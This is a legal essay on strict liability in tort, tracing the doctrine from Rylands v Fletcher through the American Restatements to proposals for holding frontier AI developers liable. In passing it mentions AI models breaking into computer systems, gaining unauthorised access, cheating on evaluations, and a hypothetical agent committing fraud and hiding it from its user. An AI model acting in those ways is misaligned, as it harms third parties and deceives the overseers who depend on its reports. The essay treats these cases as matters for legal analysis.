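Later judges made so many exceptions that the rule now covers very little. A business acting under statutory powers is usually liable only for negligence. The company that owned the Bradfield reservoir had such powers, so the rule would not have helped the people flooded by it. Owners can also escape liability if the cause was an exceptional natural event or a stranger's act, such as a vandal blocking a washbasin and turning on the tap.

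In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947) the House of Lords refused to turn the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* into a general principle about dangerous enterprises. The government had sent Mrs Read to inspect a munitions factory, where a shell exploded and injured her in August 1942. She did not allege negligence, and she lost because nothing had escaped from the factory's land. If the same explosion had damaged the house next door, its owner would have had a better claim.

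Liability was harder to decide when nobody knew that a substance could cause the kind of harm it did. Two early cases favoured the victim. In 1908 the Court of Appeal held a Bristol tramway company liable when fumes from its creosoted paving blocks damaged a nursery garden, although such blocks had been used for years without any known harm. A judge in the court below had compared creosote to the wild animals in the older cases. During the First World War, a fire at a munitions factory set off a chemical that had never been known to explode, and the company had to pay its neighbours.

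In *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1993), the House of Lords reached the opposite result. A tannery had used a solvent called PCE to degrease pelts, and until 1976 workers regularly spilled small amounts on the concrete floor. At least 3,200 litres seeped into the chalk below, though everyone would have expected the spills to evaporate. Some of the solvent collected in pools about 50 metres down, and groundwater slowly dissolved it and carried it towards a water company's borehole 1.3 miles away.

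The company had bought the borehole in 1976, after tests showed that the water was wholesome. In August 1983 a chemist from its testing laboratory analysed the tap water at his own home and found PCE. New European standards barred the company from supplying the water, so it developed another source. The Court of Appeal awarded it £1,064,886 plus interest.

The House of Lords reversed that award. Lord Goff accepted that storing large amounts of chemicals was "an almost classic case of non-natural use", and that taking care to prevent an escape would be no defence. But the tannery was liable only if it could have foreseen damage of the relevant type. Before 1976, the only harm a reasonable supervisor would have foreseen was that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody. *Reasonable Foreseeability of Harm as an Element of Nuisance* describes this as a conditional test of what damage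 was foreseeable if an escape occurred, so the escape itself can be a complete surprise.

In Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather, a tannery's solvent was still seeping from underground pools when the case reached the House of Lords, and its dangers were known by then. Lord Goff nevertheless refused to make the tannery strictly liable for the continuing damage, because the solvent had passed beyond its control before anyone could have foreseen the problem. A developer that had published a model for anyone to copy could make a similar argument about dangers that emerged later.

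Goff also thought that Parliament should generally decide which high-risk operations carry strict liability. A statute can name the activities and set precise limits, so that businesses know when they would be liable.

In *Transco*, a water pipe leaked in an 11-storey block of council flats in Stockport. The water soaked an old railway embankment until part of it collapsed, leaving 27 metres of high-pressure gas main unsupported. Transco, which owned the main, spent £93,681 on repairs and sued the council without alleging negligence. It lost because supplying water to flats was an ordinary use of land that no one would have thought especially hazardous.

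Lord Bingham restated the rule in *Transco*. The defendant must have done something quite out of the ordinary for the place and time, and must have recognised, or ought reasonably to have recognised, that it would create "an exceptionally high risk of danger or mischief" if there were an escape, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". The rule protects only interests in land, so it gives no damages for personal injury. Lord Hoffmann concluded that all the intellectual effort spent on the rule had "brought forth a mouse". The lawyers in the case could not point to any reported claim that had succeeded under it since 1945.

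Australia's High Court had already absorbed the rule in *Rylands* into negligence, by five judges to two, in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994). A contractor's welding had set fire to cardboard cartons of an insulating material that burns fiercely, and the fire destroyed a company's frozen vegetables. The majority held the port authority liable because it had a duty to ensure that its contractor took care. They added that reasonable care in a very dangerous activity could amount almost to "a guarantee of safety".

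Paterson supports the decision and thinks this version of negligence comes very close to strict liability. The two dissenting judges feared that neighbours would lose protection. The difference between negligence and strict liability is likely to matter most when a danger was hard to discover, because a defendant held to a demanding standard of care can still show that no amount of care would have revealed it.

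### The American tests

American courts were more willing to develop a general rule about dangerous activities. In 1822 a New York court heard a case against Guille, a balloonist who had landed in Swan's vegetable garden. A crowd broke in to help him or to watch, and trampled the vegetables. Guille had to pay for the crowd's damage as well as his own. He knew that he could not steer the balloon, though he could not have known that it would land in that garden.

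The second Restatement, published in 1977, sets out the modern rule in two sections. Section 519 makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the resulting harm to people, land or belongings, even if they took "the utmost care" to prevent it. The liability extends only to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

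- (a) the activity carries a high degree of risk;
- (b) any harm is likely to be great;
- (c) reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
- (d) the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- (e) it is unsuited to the place where it happens;
- (f) its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Courts weigh these factors together, and no single one is decisive. All six supported treating ballooning over New York in 1822 as ultrahazardous. But judges could easily disagree about an activity that was dangerous and unusual but also very useful.

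The third Restatement replaced the list with a two-part test in section 20. First, the activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Second, it must not be in common usage. As Simons notes, the new test expressly drops the activity's value to the community as a separate factor, so a useful activity can carry strict liability.

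The first part of the test covers only the risk that remains when everyone takes care, not just the defendant. An accident that would not have happened unless a supplier, a contractor or the victim had been careless doesn't count towards that risk. The risk must also be foreseeable, so an activity whose dangers nobody could have recognised does not pass the test, however harmful it turns out to be.

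Common usage has a broad meaning. Supplying electricity counts as common even if only one company in a town does it, because the wires reach nearly every home. Simons finds it hard to justify the requirement that an abnormally dangerous activity not be in common usage, since driving is common but still puts pedestrians who never drive at risk. In practice, few activities have qualified as abnormally dangerous, and in some states blasting is the only one.

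### Blasting, petrol and a toxic chemical

Even blasting did not always carry strict liability. In New York, a blaster whose debris landed on a neighbour's property was long held liable without fault, but if the shock wave destroyed a building there, the neighbour had to prove negligence. Christensen (1951) reports in *Torts-Strict Liability for Ultra-Hazardous Activities* that Maine still required fault in a 1950 case about vibration damage.

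New York's highest court abandoned the distinction in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969). Contractors building a tunnel in Brooklyn had set off 194 sticks of dynamite about 125 feet from Spano's garage and wrecked it. Spano did not try to prove that they had been careless, and the court held that he did not need to, because blasting involves a substantial risk however much care people take. The court considered who should pay for the damage, not whether the contractors should have been allowed to blast.

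Blasting also easily meets the newer test. Few people do it, and even a skilled crew cannot be sure how a particular charge will affect the ground or a nearby wall, though the general danger is obvious to everyone.

In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of petrol came loose from its truck in Washington State and landed on a road below the highway. Carol House drove into the spilled fuel and died in the fire. The jury found for the truck's driver and owner, but the state's supreme court ordered strict liability. It reasoned that hauling thousands of gallons of petrol at highway speed was extremely dangerous even with care, and that a fire was likely to destroy the evidence of what had gone wrong.

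That second reason concerns what a court can find out after an accident, not what anyone could have predicted before it. Simons considers it weak, as does the third Restatement. Courts can already use *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets them infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it. A trailer breaking away from its truck seems a good example.

A court might also decide *Siegler* differently under section 20. Petrol tankers are a familiar sight, and Simons cites a 2000 federal decision that treated carrying chemicals on major highways as common usage.

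The best-known American refusal to impose strict liability arose from a leaking railway car. American Cyanamid had loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, into a leased tank car. Between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons spilled in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs, and about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily, according to Judge Moran's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987). The railway that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up and sued Cyanamid. In the trial court, the Northern District of Illinois, Moran held the company strictly liable. The law professor Sykes notes that he relied heavily on the factors in section 520.

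In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1990), the Seventh Circuit reversed the ruling. Acrylonitrile does not eat through steel, Judge Richard Posner noted, so the car probably leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly. If careful handling prevents such leaks, he reasoned, the threat of liability for negligence should be enough to prevent them. LSD.Law's *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company, Cross-Appellant v. American Cyanamid Company, Cross-Appellee* draws out the more general point that a court should look at the danger of the activity, not of the substance.

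Posner also considered whether strict liability might push shippers to avoid cities. He doubted this would help, because the main railway lines meet in cities. A detour could be longer and use worse track, making an accident more likely.

Posner's argument is persuasive if the leak was avoidable. Nobody predicted it, but ordinary inspections can prevent accidents that nobody predicts. His approach has a drawback for the railway, which would have to work out whether the shipper, the car's owner, another railway or its own staff had been careless. The third Restatement criticises Posner for leaving out the ethical arguments for strict liability.

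### The frightened mink

The operator of an abnormally dangerous activity is not strictly liable for every harm that follows from it. The standard example involves a mink farm below Rattlesnake Ledge in Washington State. The Preston Mill Company was building a logging road about two and a quarter miles away. *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*, a summary of the case, says that the company used customary explosives and methods and blasted twice a day, usually with no more than 50 pounds of powder. The noise and vibration frightened mother mink into killing their kittens.

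The farmer, B. W. Foster, sued for strict liability and, in the alternative, for nuisance. The trial judge held the company strictly liable for losses after it received notice of the problem, and awarded Foster $1,953.68. The Washington Supreme Court overturned the award in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954). Blasting carries strict liability because it can throw rocks, crack walls and injure people. Distant noise that upsets nervous animals is a different danger, and many harmless activities could have upset them in the same way.

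Before Foster lost, the Utah courts had dismissed a similar claim by another mink farmer. According to *Madsen v. East Jordan Irr. Co.*, an irrigation company blasted only 100 yards from the farm in May 1941, and 108 mother mink killed 230 kittens.

Strict liability in *Foster* and *Rylands* depended on whether the harm was of the kind that made the activity dangerous, not on what the defendant knew. The company in *Foster* was not strictly liable even though it knew what its blasting was doing to the mink. The owners in *Rylands* had no idea that their water could reach the mine, but they were strictly liable because flooding is what makes a reservoir dangerous, whatever route the water takes. Similarly, a blaster is strictly liable for a rock that flies in an unexpected direction and breaks a window, even if no earlier blast had thrown a rock that far.

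The kind of danger must therefore be known or knowable, but the defendant need not be able to predict how or when it will cause harm. English law reached much the same position in *Cambridge Water*, although earlier cases, like the one about creosote, had pointed the other way. A warning such as Foster's might also help to show negligence or nuisance, since a company that knows about the mink can be expected to consider moving its blasts to another season.

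### Why a careful person should pay

Arguments for strict liability usually start from the risk that remains when everyone has been careful, which strict liability shifts from the victims to the person carrying on the activity. That risk alone does not explain why the loss should shift, since careful drivers also kill people and the law does not make them strictly liable. Simons complains that the second Restatement did little more than repeat the rule as if it were a reason.

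Residual risk can be predictable overall. A blasting company might know how often its blasts crack walls without knowing which blast will do it. Care cannot remove the risk because the company cannot predict which blast will cause damage, but the case for strict liability is no stronger if the company doesn't know the overall rate either. Section 20 would not cover a danger that nobody could foresee.

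A second justification is that the risk is not reciprocal, which also distinguishes owning a tiger from owning a dog. The legal scholar George Fletcher gave the classic account of this idea in 1972. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same extent, but a homeowner beside a blasting site poses no comparable risk to the blaster. This reasoning does not depend on unpredictability, because a blaster who could forecast every cracked wall would still be imposing a one-sided risk.

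The third Restatement adds that the blaster is usually acting for its own benefit. Knowledge of the risk strengthens the case for liability here, because someone who knows the risk and goes ahead has chosen to gain at a neighbour's expense. The same argument explains why an airline passenger has to prove negligence, while some states let a person on the ground recover without proving it. Simons accepts the argument but notes that it is hard to limit, because blasting makes buildings cheaper and so, in a loose sense, benefits everybody, including the neighbour whose wall it damages.

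He is more critical of the Restatement's claim that blasters should pay because they are practically the only cause of the damage. A driver who has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian is the only cause of the injury in the same everyday sense, but is not strictly liable.

Economists put more weight on the activity level, meaning how much of something people do. A court can decide whether an explosive charge was too large, but it is much less able to decide whether a company should have blasted 40 times rather than 60, or dug the tunnel by machine. If the company pays for all the damage, it has a reason to consider those questions itself. Steven Shavell formalized this argument in 1980.

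The activity-level argument does not depend on unpredictability either, and ignorance of the danger can undermine it. A company will not blast less because of a danger it has never imagined. It might blast less if it knew that its line of work tended to cause expensive harm that no one foresaw, or if an insurer charged it more for that reason. The tannery in *Cambridge Water* had no such warning, so a rule making it pay in the 1990s could hardly have changed how it handled solvent in the 1960s.

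Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, gives a justification for strict liability that is more relevant to unpredictability. Scholars who think tort law exists to right wrongs between people have trouble with strict liability, because a careful defendant does not seem to have wronged anybody. Tilley answers that the wrong lies in handing a task that affects other people to something that cannot care about them.

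Once somebody lights the fuse, dynamite cannot notice people, judge what they are likely to do, and adjust in time to avoid hurting them, as a person dealing with others does. In Tilley's view, using dynamite can be sensible, cheap and low-risk, and still wrong the person it injures. The same reasoning applies to algorithms. Tilley would apply negligence if software assists a driver who stays in control, and strict liability if it replaces the driver.

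Live human attention is valuable largely because nobody can plan for every situation in advance. If a blaster could foresee exactly who would walk past and when, it would matter much less that dynamite cannot notice them. Still, Tilley's argument applies equally to unpredictable injuries and to the few that a company fully expects its technology to cause.

The theory has trouble explaining where strict liability stops. Nearly every machine is unable to detect the people near it, yet many are not subject to strict liability. The water pipe in *Transco* could not detect that it was undermining a gas main, nor could the tank car in *Indiana Harbor* detect the workers around it, but neither defendant was strictly liable. Tilley limits the theory by asking what the community accepts, which would presumably excuse household plumbing. That limit brings back something very like common usage and raises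 the question of how familiar a dangerous technology has to become before its victims must prove fault.

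## The case for strict liability of frontier developers

Three American law professors have argued that courts should treat some work on AI the way they treat blasting, so that victims don't have to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the most developed version of the argument. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, compared AI with nuclear power, and Porcaro took up the argument in July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The three disagree about who should pay and for which harms.

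### Strangers and the limits of reasonable care

Weil's case begins with people who have no dealings with an AI company. A customer who suffers harm from a model can take their business elsewhere, which gives the developer some reason to be careful. A stranger has no such leverage. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that developers and users keep the benefits of AI systems while leaving many of the costs to others, so they will spend too little on protecting strangers unless the law makes them pay. (Developers also give strangers some benefits for which they earn nothing, which is a leading argument on the other side.)

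Negligence law sometimes makes developers pay for harm their systems cause, but Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question about care. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. Weil expects that in an AI case, a court would likewise check whether the developer had used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was sensible to build that kind of model at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

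Strict liability lets the developer decide whether and how widely to deploy a model, and makes it pay for the harm if it decides wrongly. Economists make the same activity-level argument about blasting. The argument fits frontier AI better than it fitted the tannery in *Cambridge Water*, which had no reason to expect a surprise, because frontier developers have published accounts of several surprises. A developer that knew it would pay for harm from the next one could release its model later or give it fewer permissions, even without knowing what the surprise would be.

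Weil also thinks liability suits AI risk because experts disagree about how large the risk is. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous a model is. Under strict liability, a developer that thinks the danger is slight can go ahead, and it will pay little if it is right.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few labs (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). It also argues, more strangely, that we can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. If that were the only problem, the obvious remedy would be to enforce negligence law against them. Strict liability changes the outcome when a firm was careful, or when nobody can find out whether it was.

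### Frontier models under the Restatement test

The third Restatement's test first requires that the risk be foreseeable. Porcaro argues that it is, based on what developers report. Their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems, partly because developers train them on such tasks, and the guardrails are bound to be imperfect. A developer that has publicly warned of these dangers would struggle to argue in court that they were unforeseeable.

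The harder requirement to meet is that the risk remains even when developers take reasonable care. The Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because tighter isolation of the test or closer monitoring might have prevented it. Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access also involved a misconfigured connection to the internet. A judge who followed Posner's reasoning about the leaking railway car would ask why the threat of negligence liability was not enough. Tendencies that persist after developers try to remove them are better evidence. Even the best model in Gray Swan's comparison cheated occasionally, which suggests a risk that care does not remove, though most of that cheating would never physically injure anyone.

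Henson applies the six factors of the second Restatement to a tool that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that it may count as abnormally dangerous. But Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed this kind of bias in 2019, found that they could remove most of it by changing what the tool predicted. The bias is therefore a poor candidate for strict liability, because a better design largely removes it.

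Henson also claims that unpredictability itself favours strict liability. She argues that the makers of AI do not know precisely what it is doing, so a victim would struggle to show that a particular harm was foreseeable. She would therefore revise the six factors and drop two of them, common usage and unsuitability to the place. This appears to conflict with the third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk, but her comparison with nuclear power suggests a way round the conflict. In the 1950s nobody could say how a particular reactor would fail, but people knew what escaping radiation could do. Much the same is true of a model that can break into computers. Henson's version would still extend the law further than the Restatement does, because it would also cover harm from tendencies nobody has yet imagined.

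#### Common usage

Many people use chatbots, so a developer could argue that its activity is in common usage, as supplying electricity is. Weil would have to reply that the dangerous activity is training and deploying advanced models with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties, which few firms do. That reply is strongest for research models that the developer never releases, like the main one in the Hugging Face breach, and weaker for a model that millions of people consult every day.

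It may also weaken with time. Abilities that only the largest models have today tend to appear later in cheaper ones, so an activity that is rare when a court first considers it may be common ten years later. Henson avoids the problem by dropping the factor, but this removes one of the doctrine's main limits. A better answer is that a court would classify the most capable models of the day, and could reclassify older ones as people gained experience with them. Courts would then have to keep redrawing the line, probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

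#### Selling a dangerous thing

Courts usually impose strict liability for a dangerous activity on the person who carries it on, not on whoever sold the equipment. A contractor who sets off dynamite is strictly liable on this ground, but the dynamite's manufacturer is not. American courts have mostly refused to extend this liability to gun makers when criminals use their guns. An AI developer could similarly argue that it only supplies a model and that the user carries on the activity.

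This would be a good defence for a firm that handed over copies of its model and had no further involvement. Most frontier developers instead run their models as a service. They receive each request, can refuse it, and can cut off a customer, so they are more like a blasting contractor who takes orders than a dynamite factory. Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. The defence does not apply to training and internal testing, because the developer is plainly carrying on the activity itself. It is strongest for developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained model for anyone to download.

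#### Data and money

The test also requires physical harm. Henson accepts this limit and would apply strict liability only to injuries to people, land or personal property. Libel and investment losses would stay under the ordinary rules. Porcaro expects someone to challenge this limit in court, perhaps after a data breach or a scam that relied on a hosted model. A court might extend the doctrine most readily when a cyberattack also causes physical damage, such as by shutting down a hospital's equipment. Otherwise, Porcaro suggests that state legislatures act, since tort law is mostly state law.

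Weil accepts that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would be a significant extension of the law. Even if a court made that extension, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that makes frontier models abnormally dangerous. It would cover harm from a model breaking into a power station, but a taxpayer harmed by a model misreading a tax form would have to prove negligence or rely on a contract.

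On balance, the case for strict liability under the existing test is reasonable for training, testing and internal use of models with known dangerous abilities that could cause physical harm. It is weaker for ordinary commercial use, and weaker still when the only loss is data or money.

### Charging for disasters too large to compensate

Strict liability gives a developer no financial reason to prevent a disaster it expects never to pay for. Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible, because nobody would be left to sue or no firm could pay.

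Gabriel Weil proposes a new use of punitive damages, which courts normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. Victims of smaller accidents, which AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes as "nearly catastrophic", would receive an extra award reflecting the larger disaster that might have happened.

In the simplest case, suppose that releasing a model has a probability q of causing an accident the developer can pay for, and a probability r of causing a disaster it cannot pay for, which would cost H. The expected cost of the disaster is r × H. The developer can only pay after the smaller accident, which happens with probability q, so the extra award A has to satisfy q × A = r × H. This gives

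A = rH / q

The developer pays this on top of ordinary compensation.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident costing $50 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. Dividing that by the 1% chance of the accident gives an extra award of $10 billion. Suppose also that $20 million of additional testing would halve both chances. If the developer owed only compensation for the accident, its expected bill would be $500,000. Testing would save it only $250,000, so it would not pay for the testing. With the extra award, its expected bill would be $100.5 million, and testing would save it about $50 million, well over the $20 million cost.

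The formula assumes that the same precautions reduce both risks by the same proportion. But a $1 million patch might halve the chance of the accident and do nothing about the disaster. If the award stays at $10 billion, this patch also saves the developer about $50 million in expected damages. The developer would then save money by making the warning accident less likely, while the risk of disaster stayed the same.

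Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller accident would also tend to reduce the larger risk. In the example, if a precaution halved the chance of the accident but cut the chance of the disaster by only a quarter, the right award would be $5 billion. A court might grant a large award after a model deceived its operators to commit fraud, since a more capable model with the same tendency could do far worse. The court would have much less reason to do so after a model miscalculated a drug dose.

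Somebody also has to estimate r. Weil would leave this to juries, who would hear expert witnesses and pick a figure from the range that a reasonable person could have reached. That range is very wide. In the example, the award would be $1 billion if jurors put the chance of disaster at one in a million, and $1 trillion if they put it at one in a thousand. Weil's point that liability works despite disagreement holds for accidents that have happened, because the loss can be measured, but not for this part of the award, which depends on the number that experts dispute.

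American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court warned that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. The Court had earlier upheld an award 526 times the actual loss in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants awards against developers who may have been careful. In his summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil describes the changes as feasible but says courts or legislatures would need to act. A statute would at least give developers notice of what they might owe.

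### Compulsory insurance

An award of $10 billion does little good if the developer goes bankrupt before paying it. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems. The required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer would have to price the risk before any accident happened, and would presumably want to see the developer's test results first.

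Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay a policyholder's punitive damages. Weil's scheme would need legislation to allow such coverage in those states, because punitive damages provide most of the scheme's incentive.

Henson takes her model from the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 to make private nuclear power insurable. Each operator buys its own policy. If an accident costs more than that policy covers, every licensed operator pays a share of the excess, up to a set amount. Operators must also waive their defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so victims need to prove only that the accident caused their losses.

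Applied to AI, the second layer would make each developer pay for its rivals' accidents as well as its own. Firms might then press one another to adopt better safety practices, but a developer might also take less care if its competitors would share the cost. Henson's scheme also caps liability because she wants to encourage the industry's growth as well as protect the public. A low cap would defeat Weil's aim of making developers face the full risk they create.

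### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template bill published in July, would write strict liability for frontier AI into the law of any state that passes it. Section 5 declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, so a court would not have to apply the Restatement test.

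Developers would be liable only for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of these:

- the death of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure or similarly vital assets;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from a single event or from all of one developer's models over twelve months. Property damage is also counted over twelve months. The infrastructure category does not require physical harm, so it would cover an attack that disabled a payment system without breaking anything.

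Section 4 expressly bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, or "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". The developer could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that its own contribution was too remote, that the harm fell below the threshold, or that the victim sued more than six years after discovering the injury.

The rule for open-weight models is different. A developer that publishes a model is strictly liable for five years, including for versions that other people derive from it, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm. Foreseeability therefore limits liability for models that the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw, which is a concession to the argument about sellers. This gives developers of open models a defence that developers of closed models would not have.

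If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the victim could recover full damages from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. Deployers, users, cloud providers and universities would be exempt from the new liability if they are independent of the developer, though victims could still sue them under existing law. A developer could not pass the cost to its business customers by contract. The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, but the cap would not apply to harm to critical infrastructure.

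The bill answers the objection about drawing lines by setting a numerical threshold. It defines a frontier developer as one that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and controls a frontier model. The model must work in at least two areas of human thought and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The last condition excludes little once a catastrophe has occurred, because the catastrophe is itself evidence that the model could cause one. The computing threshold is clear but crude, because a firm that reached the same capabilities with less computing would fall outside the definition. The drafters put the figure in square brackets so that each legislature could choose its own.

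The model bill's thresholds for harm are a more serious problem. If a developer's models killed 99 people in a year, each family would have to prove negligence or a product defect. After a hundredth death, the families could apparently sue without proving either. Strict liability for blasting has no such threshold and covers even one cracked wall. The thresholds let the Future of Life Institute propose a bill that affects very few firms and events, but they leave both of the 2026 incidents to negligence law. The bill also reverses the approach of Weil, who would charge developers heavily for smaller accidents because a disaster may be impossible to pay for. It applies only to disasters and includes neither his punitive damages nor compulsory insurance.

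### Rhode Island and Congress

Weil helped design a very different rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Weil illustrates it with a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals identities and hides what it has done, so that even a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have protected them, but there may be no such precaution.

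Under the bill, a plaintiff would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable. Where a tort depends on a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, the court would presume that the model had whatever state of mind the court would infer from similar behaviour by a human, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

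This approach avoids the Restatement's difficulties. It needs no threshold of capability, and it is not limited to physical harm, since torts such as fraud cause financial loss. But it applies only when the model does something that would be wrongful if a person did it. If a model caused an accident that a careful human might also have caused, the victim would still have to prove that the developer was negligent.

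Federal proposals followed the breaches of summer 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. In October, Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

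The most ambitious proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service dates the announcement of the draft text to 2 December. Most of the proposal concerns safety standards and government testing, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

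Under such a rule, a victim could base a claim on the fact that nobody intended what the model did. The developer could hardly disagree, since that is its usual excuse. Hugging Face would have a promising claim without having to prove physical damage or a hundred deaths. A paying customer harmed by the same model would not, because a customer is not a third party. Much would depend on the defences, such as whether a developer could reduce the damages it owed by showing that the victim had poor security.

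On 4 December 2026 the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Maloy was its only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues note that neither it nor the two rival frontier AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, so a state could adopt the Future of Life Institute's bill or a version of Rhode Island's even if Congress passed any of the three.

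## The case for negligence liability adapted to AI

Most legal scholars who write about AI want to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan disagrees, partly because many of them had self-driving cars and medical devices in mind. A system that only steers cars can hurt people in fairly few ways, but a frontier model can do harm while tutoring, diagnosing, writing code or negotiating. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits such a model better than a rule designed for dynamite, because the same flexible standard applies to every risky activity. Negligence law also already covers AI, so a developer that carelessly lets thieves copy its model, or carelessly tests a dangerous one in-house, can be liable without any new statute.

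### Whose carelessness counts

Software can't be careless in the way a person can, so Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care in designing, training and using it. A firm should not be able to reduce its duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent. If a human adviser would owe clients the highest standard of care, a firm that gives the same advice through a program should owe it too.

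Ayres and Balkin's main example is a model that invents a criminal record for a real person. They would ask whether the developer chose training material carefully, filtered harmful output, tested the model and fixed problems as they came up. It makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice, and comparing it to a sloppy journalist doesn't help because the model was not doing research. Ayres and Balkin agree with Ramakrishnan only in part, because they would keep strict liability wherever the law already applies it to humans.

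Others would borrow from medical malpractice law. Ramakrishnan cites Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) as suggesting a professional standard of care for AI developers. Courts usually judge a doctor by what competent doctors do, so a judge could ask what competent developers do before releasing a model, instead of deciding from scratch how much testing is enough.

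Very few firms build frontier models, and they may all neglect the same precaution. Under ordinary negligence law, courts can still hold them liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them. A standard based on professional custom would limit courts' power to do this, and the customs of AI development are only a few years old.

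Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability on more theoretical grounds. He argues that no current theory of tort law could justify one set of rules for harm from AI and another for everything else. He adds that AI activities differ too much for a single rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. He would leave potential catastrophes to specific legislation and rely on insurance for most losses that are nobody's legal fault.

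This argument works well against strict liability for all AI, but Weil and Porcaro would impose it only on the most capable models, under the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities. That wouldn't split tort law in two any more than the rule on blasting does. Tilley also tries to provide the kind of justification Henderson says is missing, with a theory about technology that cannot care about people.

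### Benefits the developer is not paid for

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that it will lead developers to withhold functions that are worth having. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only some of the benefits. The rest are external benefits, which go to people who don't pay the developer for them.

Suppose a chatbot helps people diagnose their illnesses, and this diagnostic help prevents 50 deaths a year but contributes to five, through plausible but mistaken diagnoses that no reasonable precaution would have avoided. If each life is worth $10 million, the help does $500 million of good and $50 million of harm a year. It also earns the developer $20 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million a year by offering it, and would presumably stop. The public would then be $450 million a year worse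 off, minus whatever the compensation was worth to the victims' families as insurance.

Under negligence, the developer could keep the function. Withdrawing it is a kind of precaution, and a court applying the Hand formula can count the 50 extra deaths as part of the burden. That burden ($500 million) is far greater than the expected harm that withdrawal would prevent ($50 million), so a careful developer that offers the function is not negligent.

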